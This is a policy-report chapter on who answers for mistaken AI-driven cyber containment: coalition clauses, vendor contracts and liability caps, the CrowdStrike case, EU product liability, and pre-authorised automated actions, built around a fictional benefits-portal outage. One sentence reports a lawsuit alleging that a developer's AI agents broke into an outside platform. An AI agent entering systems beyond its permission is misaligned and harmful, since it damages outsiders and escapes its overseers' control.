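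The model treaty clause by Nayak and colleagues has a different weakness, in that it might be more lenient than existing law on one point. It would make a state responsible for harm from an autonomous cyber weapon whose deployment it authorised, even if no human chose the target. But the state could avoid responsibility by showing that it had enough human control at deployment and that the system then acted outside its programmed limits. Article 7 gives a state no such excuse when an official exceeds their authority.

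### What a coalition agreement needs

Most of these uncertainties come from facts that the partners could have settled in writing. The agreement can decide how the partners work together and divide the costs, but it can't take away outsiders' rights under international law. It needs at least six clauses.

1. *Authority.* Name the state or organisation that directs loaned staff, and the law and procedure they follow. List the containment actions they may approve and those that need the service owner's agreement. Each partner should disclose its caveats and say when its staff must call home. In the portal case, this clause would show whether the host alone directed the analyst.
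2. *Tool ownership.* Name the partner that holds the contract for each AI tool, the partner that sets its thresholds and the partner that measures its errors. These may be three different states. Anyone who has to act on the tool's advice should receive its error rate, whatever their nationality. If the owner can't release that figure, loaned analysts should not approve shutdowns on the tool's advice alone.
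3. *Model changes.* Require the tool's owner to tell the partners before it changes the model, the threshold or the data that the tool reads. The host should be able to refuse the change or suspend the tool until someone has tested it. Emergency updates need a shorter procedure, with a test afterwards. Otherwise a partner may be relying on an error rate that belonged to last month's model.
4. *Log access.* Give the host and every state whose staff took part a right to the relevant logs, including logs on a partner's or vendor's systems. Set a deadline for handing them over and a way to remove secrets without removing the evidence of who approved what. The partners should also agree in advance how long to keep the logs.
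5. *Investigation.* Let the state whose public suffered the outage lead a joint investigation. The contributing state can keep its disciplinary powers, but it should have to make its analyst available for questioning and report what action it took. The clause should also say who decides what the public learns, so that one partner's secrecy rules don't silence all the others.
6. *Claims.* Make the host the first place for affected people to claim, because foreign states are generally immune from claims in its courts over official acts of this kind. The partners can then divide the cost. The UN's model agreement for troop contributions offers a precedent: the UN is liable to outsiders but can recover its costs from the contributing state for, among other things, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A cyber agreement should also cover people who work remotely, since the NATO rules on visiting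 forces probably don't. Approving a bad recommendation in 90 seconds may be careless without being grossly negligent, so on the UN's terms the host would probably bear the whole cost of the portal outage, unless the partners had agreed on a fixed share.

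## Holding vendors and integrators to account

Coalition partners who divide the cost of a mistaken shutdown will usually want the AI vendor to pay part of it. Whether the vendor must pay depends mainly on a contract signed long before the outage, often on the vendor's standard terms.

### What a buyer can and cannot transfer

A public body can pay a company to run most of a security operations centre, including reading alerts and isolating servers. The contract can also set a standard of performance and require the company to pay if it fails to meet that standard. But a contract cannot transfer the public body's own legal duties to the company, so regulators and parliaments will still question the public body.

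The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (May 2026) advises that accountability for outcomes should remain with the human defender. It also tells buyers to ask vendors who is accountable when the AI makes an error. These recommendations are compatible if the vendor's answer settles who must find and fix the fault, while the public body still explains any resulting outage to everyone else.

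A contract can transfer money and information. Buyers tend to argue hardest about the money, but the information may matter more, because an agency can't explain a shutdown unless it can find out why the system recommended it.

### Permitted actions, tests and model changes

The contract should first state whether the system may isolate a server or only recommend it, which servers are off limits, and who may change the threshold. Without these terms, a vendor can argue after an outage that the buyer used the system in a way nobody intended.

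A broad licence has a similar drawback, because a vendor that can't restrict a risky use has a good reason to refuse to pay for any resulting harm. In March 2026, for example, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many federal agencies, published a draft contract clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It would have let agencies use an AI system for any lawful purpose and barred the system from refusing a task because of the vendor's policies.

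US rules are more detailed on testing. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, is the procurement companion to M-25-21. It covers contracts that agencies have put out to tender since the end of September 2025, and later renewals of older ones. Each contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. When the agency runs its own evaluation, it must use test data it has defined itself. These should resemble the data the system handles in use, and the vendor should have no access to them. For a containment tool, the agency could replay three months of alerts and count how many of the proposed shutdowns were justified.

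Contracts under M-25-22 also must not stop an agency from "internally disclosing" how the vendor tests its system or what the tests found. A coalition needs a broader contract term, because sharing this information with a foreign government isn't internal disclosure. Otherwise the vendor could object when the agency tells an allied analyst how often the tool is wrong.

The memorandum is weaker on model changes. OMB only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor return to the old version if it doesn't. OMB also asks agencies to consider requiring notice of new AI features. An agency could therefore follow M-25-22 and not learn of a new model until the alerts start to look different.

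Under the final version of GSA's clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026, contractors must report within seven calendar days any material change that degrades performance or weakens safeguards, and the government may suspend use at any time, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). In the March draft, the seven days began when the contractor identified the change, by which time analysts could already be relying on the new model. The draft's better protection was a period in which agencies could use the old and new models side by side, 30 days for major versions and 15 for minor ones, although contractors only had to make a reasonable effort to provide it. An agency could use that time to run both models on the same alerts.

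Many security tools fall outside these rules. M-25-22 excludes intelligence agencies, national security systems and common commercial products with embedded AI. A general security suite with a small AI feature might qualify as one of these products, but a tool that an agency buys mainly for its AI recommendations should not. GSA's clause applies only where a large language model is a material feature of the product, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It therefore does not cover a model that only scores logins. Where the clause applies, it overrides the vendor's conflicting standard terms, including those that users accept by clicking.

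### Logs and help with an investigation

GSA's March draft required an audit trail summarising the steps between a system's input and output. It also required contractors to report security incidents within 72 hours and preserve the relevant logs for at least 90 days. These requirements are a useful start, but a mistaken shutdown might not trigger the reporting and log-preservation duties. The draft used the definition of an incident in federal law, which covers events that endanger a system "without lawful authority" or violate laws or security policies. That definition may not cover an authorised analyst isolating the wrong server.

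A contract for a containment tool should require the vendor to help investigators after a mistaken containment. The vendor should keep the logs and the version of the model that produced the recommendation, and let investigators question the engineers who know that model. The contract should say who pays for the engineers' time, since a vendor may otherwise bill an inquiry as consulting. Ninety days may be too short a time to keep logs if a parliamentary committee or court takes up the case months later.

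### How a liability cap divides a loss

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, usually what that party has to pay to outsiders. Software vendors commonly offer one for copyright and patent claims, and less often for harm from an outage. A liability cap limits the total a party has to pay under the contract, often to one year's fees. M-25-22 has no rule on either. GSA's final clause has a cap of 25% of the affected order, but it applies only to the contractor's share of the cost of removing a system after the government ends the contract for cause, not to losses from an outage.

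Let *L* be the loss the buyer can claim under the contract, *s* the share of it the vendor is legally responsible for, and *K* the liability cap. The vendor pays the smaller of *K* and *s* × *L* if it broke the contract, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose, using illustrative figures that are not facts of the case, that the agency running the benefits portal pays its vendor €1 million a year and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. The outage costs the agency €1.4 million in emergency staff, telephone lines and checks on the server. Of the 40,000 people affected, 4,000 lose an average of €200 each to overdraft charges and late rent, or €800,000 in all. Local councils spend €300,000 on emergency payments. If the vendor broke the contract and was solely at fault, the loss divides as follows.

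| Who lost money | Loss | Vendor pays | Left to bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency | €1.4 million | €1.0 million | €0.4 million |
| Claimants | €0.8 million | Nothing | €0.8 million |
| Councils | €0.3 million | Nothing | €0.3 million |
| Total | €2.5 million | €1.0 million | €1.5 million |

The claimants and councils get nothing from the vendor because they have no contract with it. If the agency decides to compensate the claimants, taxpayers pay the whole €1.5 million, since the vendor has already paid up to its cap.

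This is close to the best result the agency could get. If a court held the agency half responsible for letting a lone analyst close the portal, the agency's claim would fall to €0.7 million, below the cap. If the vendor had promised only to make recommendations, and had disclosed that 28% of them were right, it might not have broken the contract. Doubling the cap to €2 million would bring the agency at most another €0.4 million, so it may gain more by negotiating over what counts as a breach.

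### The arguments over caps

Vendors' best argument is that one fault can hit all their customers at once. If the vendor in this example had 100 such customers and one bad update caused each the same loss, the losses would total €250 million, against €100 million in annual fees. Few companies could insure that risk at a price customers would accept. Vendors also don't control which services depend on a server, or whether the person approving a shutdown has time to think.

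Sellers also warn that strict terms reduce competition. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents federal contractors, argued that unnecessarily burdensome requirements can drive companies out of the government market and leave agencies less secure. It was commenting on GSA's March draft as a whole rather than on caps. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to the revised draft, including its possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA then relaxed several provisions, which suggests that large sellers have bargaining power.

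Buyers reply that only the vendor can test a model before release or repair it afterwards, and that a low liability cap gives it less reason to do either. If the losses from a six-hour outage already exceed the cap, the vendor pays no more in damages for a sixty-hour one. The people who lose most also had no say in the contract.

The vendors are right that unlimited liability for every false alert is unrealistic, since any detector produces some. But their point about control doesn't justify a low cap on liability for what they do control. A sensible contract would cap liability for ordinary errors and set a much higher limit, or none, for releasing an untested model, hiding a known error rate or withholding logs. In many legal systems, courts already won't enforce a cap on liability for deliberate wrongdoing, and in some they won't enforce one for gross negligence.

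### The CrowdStrike outage

Gross negligence is at issue in the largest dispute so far over a failed security product. On 19 July 2024, the American company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its intrusion-detection software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and emergency call centres lost access to their systems. The update used a detection template with 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20 values, and computers crashed when they tried to read the missing one. No AI decision caused the crashes. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand.

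Some customers had set Falcon to run an older version as a precaution. It didn't help, because that setting controlled only the program, not the detection content CrowdStrike sent to it. A contract for an AI tool can leave the same gap if it requires notice of a new model but not of new thresholds or detection rules.

Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024 and put its losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike blames Delta for the airline's slow recovery and says the contract limits any damages to single-digit millions of dollars, which would be less than 2% of the claimed loss. In May 2025 a judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have found the fault by testing the update on a single computer. The ruling didn't decide whether Delta is right, and no court appears to have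 done so since.

Air passengers have had less success against CrowdStrike. A federal judge in Texas dismissed their proposed class action in June 2025, holding that the federal law deregulating airlines barred their claims. United Airlines' cyber insurer told an Illinois federal court that it owes nothing because third parties have already fully compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

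The US government also investigated how Delta treated its passengers. iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reported in June 2026 that the government had closed the case. Delta had to answer to a regulator for its service even though a supplier's mistake started the disruption, and a public body would be in the same position.

### The integrator between vendor and user

The obvious parties to a dispute like Delta's are the company that made the product and the organisation that used it. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) argue that this leaves out the integrators who connect the two. Integrators are invisible as long as they do their job well, and when a system fails, others tend to blame "design faults" or "user error".

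The paper places integrators in a "sandwich position" between developers and users. They have to tell developers what users need and explain to users what the system's output means, but they may have little power over either group. Users may be senior officials who can overrule an integrator, or dismiss one who is an outside consultant, so an integrator who sees a danger may keep quiet.

In one of the paper's historical examples, from 1942, Japanese naval operators reused a code word for a location, which helped American codebreakers identify Midway as the next target. Müller and colleagues count this as a failure of integration, because better training and procedures could have prevented it.

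They recommend mandatory training for integrators, structured discussions with users during installation and later maintenance, and minimum standards for integrators' responsibilities, ideally compatible across allies. The argument concerns AI advice on whether to go to war. It is conceptual and doesn't measure how often integrators cause failures. It may apply even better to network defence. Nobody can know what would have happened if a country had not gone to war, but a security team can usually find out whether an alert was false, and then trace which data the integrator connected and which it left out.

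An integrator in a security operations centre may choose which logs the AI system reads, which servers its recommendations can affect, and whether the approver sees the system's error rate. The contract should assign each choice to a named company or official. It should also require the integrator to list the services that depend on each server and to report objections to someone other than the manager trying to meet the deployment deadline.

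Procurement rules don't always single out integrators. GSA dropped the definition of an integrator from its final clause, and a subcontractor now falls under the clause only if it handles government data. Most integrators of security tools will be covered because they work with the agency's logs, but one that only designs the approval screen might not be. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause, but only has to use "best efforts" when vetting AI subcontractors.

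### Product liability in the EU

People outside the contract need another legal basis to claim against a vendor or integrator, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive gives some of them one. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older products. Claimants have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not fault.

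The directive treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates under their control, so a vendor could make its product defective by replacing a sound model with a worse one. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer. This could include an integrator that rebuilds a tool so that it isolates servers automatically.

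Only natural persons can claim, although insurers and others may sometimes take over their claims or bring claims for them. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless it is used only for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. It excludes purely financial loss. A patient injured because a hospital lost access to its records could have a claim, but a parent who received a benefit payment late could not. The hospital couldn't claim its own losses either.

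The patient would still have to show that the tool lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. One false alarm probably wouldn't prove this. The case would be stronger if the vendor had overstated the tool's accuracy or failed to warn that it might disconnect clinical systems. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. They can also ease the burden of proof when technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, provided the claimant shows a defect is likely.

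Under the directive, a vendor that is liable to the patient for physical harm can't rely on the cap in its contract with the hospital. It also can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the analyst who approved the shutdown, because another person's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The directive doesn't cover claims for missed payments, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so those claims depend on national law.

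American law on developers' liability is less settled. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after the company's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the break-in foreseeable. The case will test whether a developer is liable for what its agents do to an outsider.

### Companies that carry out government cyber operations

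Governments may also authorise companies to act on other people's systems. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 August, sets up a programme in which vetted US companies spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups' computers. A company may propose an operation, but two directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review every proposal and give written approval and direction before the company acts. The directors can't approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or one that would amount to a use of force under international law.

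The company acts on the government's behalf and under its supervision, so an approved operation would probably be an act of the United States under the rules on attribution. If the company finds it has gone beyond the approval, for instance by hitting a computer in the United States, it must stop and notify the government. The two departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract. The memorandum doesn't reserve any of that money for people whose systems the company damages by mistake.

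The public text contains no immunity clause. It requires the programme to comply with the main US anti-hacking law, which exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence activity by law enforcement agencies. A company can argue that this exemption covers it if it stays within its written approval, but its argument is much weaker if it goes further. American courts also recognise a defence for contractors that do what the government has validly authorised. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that a contractor cannot use this defence if it breaks federal law and the government's explicit instructions. Courts in other countries don't have to accept either argument.

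A classified annex governs parts of the programme, including how officials select targets. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* argues that the memorandum lacks key details that will determine whether the effort succeeds. One omission is AI, which companies may well use to choose the targets they propose. The memorandum also asks the government to streamline the programme with automation where appropriate. The two directors could therefore be approving machine-prepared proposals much as an analyst approves alerts.

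In *Fighting AI with AI*, Baldoni (2026) derives from the memorandum the principle that governments can use private capabilities while authority and accountability remain public. The written approvals support him on authority. The evidence on accountability is weaker, because the programme's required reports go to two White House officials and the memorandum doesn't provide for reports to Congress or the public.

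### The benefits portal's contracts

In the fictional case, the inquiry must first find out who signed the contract for the AI system. If a contributing state bought the tool for the centre, the host agency may have no contract with the vendor. The agency would then need that state's help to obtain logs or claim damages, unless the contract gave the agency those rights. This is another reason for the coalition agreement to name the contract holder for each tool.

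The next question is whether the vendor knew the 28% figure and whom it told. If the figure was in the contract or a test report, the vendor has a good defence and the agency has to explain why it accepted the risk. If the vendor advertised a much higher figure, the agency may have a claim for breach. If the system was right more often before an update, the outcome of the dispute will depend on whether the vendor had to give notice of the change.

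The integrator should explain why the tool could recommend isolating the identity server, and whether the analyst's screen showed how often such recommendations were right. An integrator that raised these problems in writing and was overruled has a strong answer.

The 40,000 people who couldn't file claims are unlikely to recover anything from the vendor. Someone whose health suffered might have a claim under the Product Liability Directive. For almost everyone else, any compensation has to come from the state that runs the portal.

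## Deciding in advance what an AI system may do without approval

A public body can rarely recover the full cost of a mistaken shutdown from its vendor, so it has good reason to decide in advance which shutdowns it is willing to risk. It can do this by pre-authorising some actions under stated conditions, so that nobody has to approve each use. For example, the head of a security operations centre might sign a rule that lets software block, for one hour, any outside address that tries 50 passwords in a minute. The analyst on shift would read about each block afterwards.

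### From the person on shift to the person who signed

When an analyst approves a shutdown, an inquiry asks what the analyst knew and had time to check. Under a standing rule, nobody on shift made the decision, so the inquiry has to question whoever signed the rule. By Thompson's test, that person's signature is one cause of every shutdown the rule produces. The usual excuses are also weaker, because the signatory had weeks to think and could have asked how often the system is wrong and which services depend on the server. Anyone in that position could have foreseen that some alerts would be false, even without knowing which ones.

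The analyst on shift has fewer duties but must watch what the software does, stop it if it goes wrong, and report cases the rule doesn't fit. An analyst who sees the software disconnect one server after another and does nothing still has to explain why.

An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security website, has a similar conclusion about military AI. According to the essay, if operators can't verify what a system proposes, more of the responsibility lies with the people who decided what the system could do, including its developers, its testers and the commanders who set its authorities.

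In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) apply the idea to electricity grids. They describe a "governance latency gap", which arises when a system must act faster than people can judge or authorise the action. A grid may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer. People must therefore exercise their authority when they design the system and set its limits. The paper describes accountability as distributed among designers, deployers, vendors and operators. This fairly describes who contributes, but it reintroduces the problem of many hands. A standing rule avoids that problem only if one named official signs it and the other contributors answer for what they told that official.

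The paper also distinguishes software that carries out one pre-approved action from agentic systems that choose among several. An official who approves five actions for an agentic system, rather than a single action, has to be able to defend each of the five in any situation where the system might choose it.

### Three versions of advance approval

Estonia, which suffered a national-scale cyberattack in 2007, has produced the version with the strongest legal safeguards. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) sets out a doctrine for defending a small state against more numerous attackers. The working group included the head of Estonia's National Cyber Security Centre, other officials, and people from companies and a university. The doctrine is a set of recommendations with no legal force of its own.

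The doctrine would let defenders act at machine speed under specific conditions defined beforehand. Parliament would write this power into law, and courts could review its use afterwards. The power would cover only systems within the country's jurisdiction, because the doctrine leaves cross-border action to coalitions. Data protection law would still apply in full, and defenders would have to rehearse using the power in joint exercises.

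A statute matters most when defenders act on someone else's system, such as when a national cyber centre disconnects a hospital's server. An agency normally already has the power to isolate its own server. The doctrine accounts for this by making a contract clause on the same terms preferable to a statute wherever the clause can achieve the same containment.

Australia's version relies on managers rather than courts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) advises government bodies, critical infrastructure providers and large companies to use automated responses that are "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible", and to name an executive accountable for the risks from both attackers' use of AI and the organisation's own. In a statement on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that people should approve high-impact actions,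 and that organisations should give AI agents more autonomy only as confidence in the agents grows. Because this guidance is only advisory, a person harmed by a badly drafted rule can't enforce the advice.

The Estonian and Australian texts also limit automation differently. Raieste and colleagues would let AI contain "low-consequence incidents" within pre-set rules, without waiting for a person. The Australian wording is safer because it describes the response rather than the incident, and a minor incident can call for a drastic response. For example, a single suspicious login on the portal's identity server may be a small matter, but isolating that server closes the portal.

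Reversibility is harder to judge than it sounds. A technician can reconnect a server in minutes, but a claimant who missed a deadline while the server was offline may not get the money back.

Yazdinejad and colleagues come closest to a form that an official could fill in. Their "autonomy envelope" has four parts:

- *Allowed actions*, such as isolating part of a network or slowing its traffic.
- *Forbidden assets and effects.* In a grid, software may filter network traffic but may not change the settings of protection relays, the devices that cut the power when a fault occurs.
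- *Duration limits*, after which automatic action ends unless a person renews it.
- *Safe failure states*, meaning what the system falls back to if its sensors fail or its confidence drops.

A second mechanism, the escalation threshold, sets when the system must hand over to a person. The system must ask for authorisation or continue with reduced powers if an action runs past its time limit, if confidence falls too low, or if the estimated risk or the effect on outsiders rises too high.

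The confidence condition must be set carefully because a model can give a high score to advice that is usually wrong. The portal's AI system might assign 95% confidence to a type of recommendation that is correct 28% of the time. Whoever sets the rule should base it on the measured share of correct recommendations and use the score only to sort them.

A public body can combine all three versions. The envelope defines what the software may do, a named executive signs it, and a court can review the result if someone challenges it.

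### The blank cheque objection

Advance approval can turn into permission for almost anything. A rule written for one model stays in force after the vendor replaces that model. Staff add servers to the list because the rule has caused no trouble. The official who signed the rule moves to another job, and the successor has never read it. Since nobody approves individual uses, people may not notice that the rule is wrong more often than before. When an outage occurs, the analyst cites the rule, and the department blames the official who approved it and has since left.

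Defenders of advance approval have three main replies.

The rule and each use of it need an expiry date. The envelope's duration limit covers each use, so after 30 minutes, say, a person must decide whether the server stays offline. The software shouldn't reconnect it automatically, because the attacker may still be there. The rule itself should lapse after a fixed period and whenever the model, the threshold or the services behind the server change. Officials can still renew a rule out of habit, so the renewal form should show how often the software used the rule, how often the software was right, and how many hours of service the public lost.

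Rehearsing an action shows whether staff can reverse it and what else stops when the server does. Raieste and colleagues call an untested fallback "a hope". The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing whether the organisation can block traffic quickly and reset every password. Rehearsal also gives a public body specific plans and findings to account for. MPs can ask to see the rehearsed plans that the DWP said it followed in November, and ask who approved them and what the rehearsals found. But exercises usually take place on quiet days, so they may underestimate the harm the action would do on a busy one.

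Courts can stop a department from using a power outside its conditions, but they are much less help with a six-hour outage, which will be over before a judge hears of it. The *Pintarich* ruling in Australia also suggests that an automated action may not count as a decision that anyone can challenge. A statute that grants advance powers should therefore treat each automated use as an act of the official who authorised the rule. The Estonian doctrine adds independent inspectors with a legal right to examine every defensive instrument that affects citizens. However, the inspectors could only recommend suspending an instrument, so the body that wrote the rule could keep using it.

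These replies answer most of the objection if the rule expires unless someone renews it. If it stays in force until someone objects, rehearsal and review depend on people having the time and interest to do them. A further safeguard is to suspend the rule automatically after its first harmful mistake, until whoever signed it has explained what happened.

The objection also applies to the usual alternative. An analyst who may isolate any server at any hour has open-ended authority too, usually with fewer written limits.

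### What an outage costs on different days

Different people hold the numbers needed to decide whether software should isolate the portal's identity server without waiting for a check. The amounts below are in millions of pounds and, like the euro figures in the contract example, are illustrative rather than taken from the case.

As in the earlier calculation about the portal, *C* is the cost of the outage that isolation causes, and the chance that the attack is real is 28%. If it is real, isolating the server at once averts a loss of 5. The alternative is to check the alert first. Assume the check is always right but takes time, so isolating the server afterwards averts a loss of only 4.

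If the software isolates at once, the agency loses *C* whether or not the attack is real, so the average benefit is 0.28 × 5 − *C*, or 1.4 − *C*. If someone checks first, the agency loses *C* only when the attack is real, so the average benefit is 0.28 × (4 − *C*), or 1.12 − 0.28*C*.

*C* might be 0.1 on a quiet night and 3 on a payment day, when an outage could delay money that people need immediately.

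| Choice | Quiet night (*C* = 0.1) | Payment day (*C* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate at once | 1.3 | −1.6 |
| Check first | 1.09 | 0.28 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The software should act at once on the quiet night, but checking first is the best choice on the payment day, when acting at once does more harm than ignoring the alert.

Waiting for a check costs £280,000 on average, because in 28% of cases it lets the attacker do another £1 million of damage. It saves 0.72*C* on average, because in 72% of cases it prevents an unnecessary outage costing *C*. The two are equal when *C* is about £390,000. Software should isolate the server at once if an outage would cost less than that, and otherwise wait for someone to check.

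The alert can be identical on both days. The security team can estimate how often such alerts are right and what an attacker could do with the server, but it doesn't know *C*, which depends on the payment calendar, filing deadlines and whether the telephone lines can handle the extra calls. If the team sets *C* itself, it will probably count what it knows about, such as engineers' overtime, and arrive at a value closer to 0.1 than to 3.

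The service owner therefore has to set *C* and answer for it. The owner can do this without an exact figure by marking the days on which an outage would cost more than £390,000, and the integrator can load that calendar into the tool.

The owner and the security team can also reduce *C*. Suppose the payment-day cost of 3 comes from a six-hour outage, at £500,000 an hour. If the team could recognise a false alert and reconnect the server within half an hour, a false alarm would cost only 0.25. Isolating at once would then yield 0.28 × (5 − 3) − 0.72 × 0.25, or 0.38, compared with 0.28 from checking first, so quick reconnection can justify immediate isolation even on a payment day. The fictional centre took six hours to reconnect, so it couldn't have justified immediate isolation this way.

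A working fallback has a similar effect. In 2017, Estonia suspended the certificates on some 750,000 identity cards because their chips had a flaw. According to Raieste and colleagues, the country kept functioning because people had more than one way to prove who they were.

The model leaves out a good deal:

- No real check is perfect, and a person who checks under pressure may wave the recommendation through. That makes checking worth less than the table suggests.
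- The 28% may not hold on a payment day. Unusually heavy traffic could set off more false alerts, and a real attack on that day could do more damage.
- Attackers can adapt. Someone who learns the rule could trigger the alert on purpose so that the agency shuts down its own portal.
- The sums hide who bears the loss. A cost of £75 to each of 40,000 people gives the same total as £75,000 to each of 40.
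- There may be milder actions, such as blocking new administrator logins while the portal stays open.

These gaps are reasons to set the limit cautiously and revisit it. The rule should still include *C*, because leaving it out treats the cost of an outage as zero.

### The same choice in patching

A patch is an update that closes a security flaw, but it can also break the service it protects. Installing a patch at once gives attackers less time, while testing it first makes an outage less likely. The time available for testing is shrinking because attackers are exploiting flaws sooner after they become public. Raieste and colleagues cite figures that put the average gap at about two months in 2018–19 and five days in 2023. The Cipher Brief cites a different tracker, on which the average fell below a month only in 2025 and below a day in 2026. The average falls steeply in both sets of figures,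 although the levels differ.

US federal civilian agencies already have a standing rule on this. A 2026 directive from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets patching deadlines as short as three days, according to Risky Bulletin's *In the age of AI, CISA changes federal patching rules*. The directive's criteria include whether attackers already exploit a flaw, how easily they can automate the attack and how much access it gives them. None of these concerns the people who use the system. An agency can get more time by isolating the affected system until staff have updated it. Isolation replaces a possible outage with a certain one, so the service owner should have a say in the decision.

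The Australian Signals Directorate asks an organisation's board or executive committee to openly accept more risk of brief outages and bad patches in internet-facing services, so that the organisation can patch automatically where a bad patch is unlikely or easy to undo. If a patch later takes the service down for an hour, the board or committee will already have said it accepted that risk.

A series of outages in November 2026 showed what can go wrong, but officials have linked only one of the main outages to security patches of this kind. On 17 November, the US National Security Agency's (NSA) internal classified network began to fail. The agency staggered arrivals at its headquarters and closed the site to most employees by the evening (Matishak, 2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*). The network appeared to be fixed by 20 November (DiMolfetta,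 2026, *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*).

The NSA attributed the trouble to "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after an October alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, had caused some systems to "not come back up" (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). The article also reports that AI had helped to find the PHP flaws. Matishak's source confirmed the link to PHP, but Matishak wrote that it was unknown whether AI or people had found the vulnerability that prompted this maintenance.

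There is less evidence that the NSA rushed. It had publicly recommended the PHP patches on 21 October, 27 days before its own network failed. An investigator would need to know who chose the date, whether anyone had tested the patch on a copy of the network, and whether staff had a way to undo it.

The other large outages that month had different stated causes:

- *Microsoft, 11 November.* Email and other workplace services failed worldwide. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer, and said that AI had not caused the outage. Grantham-Philips and colleagues note that the company didn't specify the purpose of the fix.
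- *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November.* A network failure stopped flights from taking off nationwide for more than four hours. The FAA's contractor, L3Harris, blamed two incompatible types of router, according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. A recent switch from copper wire to fibre on one circuit had made the problem worse.
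- *JPMorgan Chase, 16 November.* The bank said that a software bug had affected its internal hardware and delayed transactions.
- *Apple, 17 November.* Some services failed after an internal update.

These cases still concern the timing and testing of changes, but they aren't evidence that flaws found by AI are forcing mistakes. Early explanations were unreliable. Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, recalled that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, had suggested on television that AI may have caused the halt to flights. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) denied that a coordinated attack was behind the outages.

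The FAA's response to a communications failure is a useful model for standing rules. The agency stopped installing new routers (Richardson, 2026, *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*), withdrawing approval for a whole class of changes while engineers looked for the cause.

Clayton has since warned that "glitches, gaps, interruptions in service" will happen (Francis, 2026, *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages*). He is probably right, but a general warning doesn't authorise anything, and he named no service, limit or official. An Australian board that follows the official advice, by contrast, accepts brief outages in its own services and can answer for that choice. Mullin's plan is more practical than Clayton's warning. He told Congress that the government would ask companies to warn customers before major upgrades. A service owner who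 knows the date of a change can at least keep it away from payment day.

### Who may authorise each action

A defensible rule for the benefits portal would name the identity server and the conditions for isolating it. Software could isolate the server without approval only on days when the service owner has marked the cost of an outage as less than £390,000. A duty officer would have to decide within 30 minutes whether the server stays offline, and the rule would lapse with each new version of the model. The service owner would sign for the cost of an outage and the head of security for the system's error rate. Because the portal belongs to an EU state, NIS2 would require the agency's management body to approve the arrangement.

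Under such a rule, the loaned analyst couldn't have closed the portal alone on a payment day, but the shutdown would have needed no approval on a quiet night. If the alert then proved false, the two signatories would have to explain the outage, and the duty officer would have to explain any downtime after the first half hour.

The table applies the same approach to other actions a benefits agency might take. No law prescribes this exact allocation.

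| Action | Can staff reverse it? | Effect on services | Who may authorise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one outside address for an hour | Yes, in minutes | Usually none | Head of security, by standing rule |
| Lock one employee's account | Yes, in minutes | One person can't work | Head of security, by standing rule, with a number the employee can call |
| Isolate the identity server on a quiet night | Yes, if staff have rehearsed it | Portal closed to few people | Service owner and head of security, by standing rule with a 30-minute limit |
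| Isolate the identity server on a payment day | The connection, yes; missed payments and deadlines, only in part | Portal closed to many people in need | Duty officer, after a check and with the service owner's agreement |
| Install an urgent patch that staff can undo | Yes, usually within the hour | Possible short outage | Service owner, by standing rule for agreed hours |
| Install an urgent patch that staff can't undo | No | Possible long outage | Service owner, case by case, after a test on a copy |
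| Lock thousands of claimants' accounts | Slowly, as each person proves their identity | Each person loses access | Head of the agency, case by case, with legal advice |
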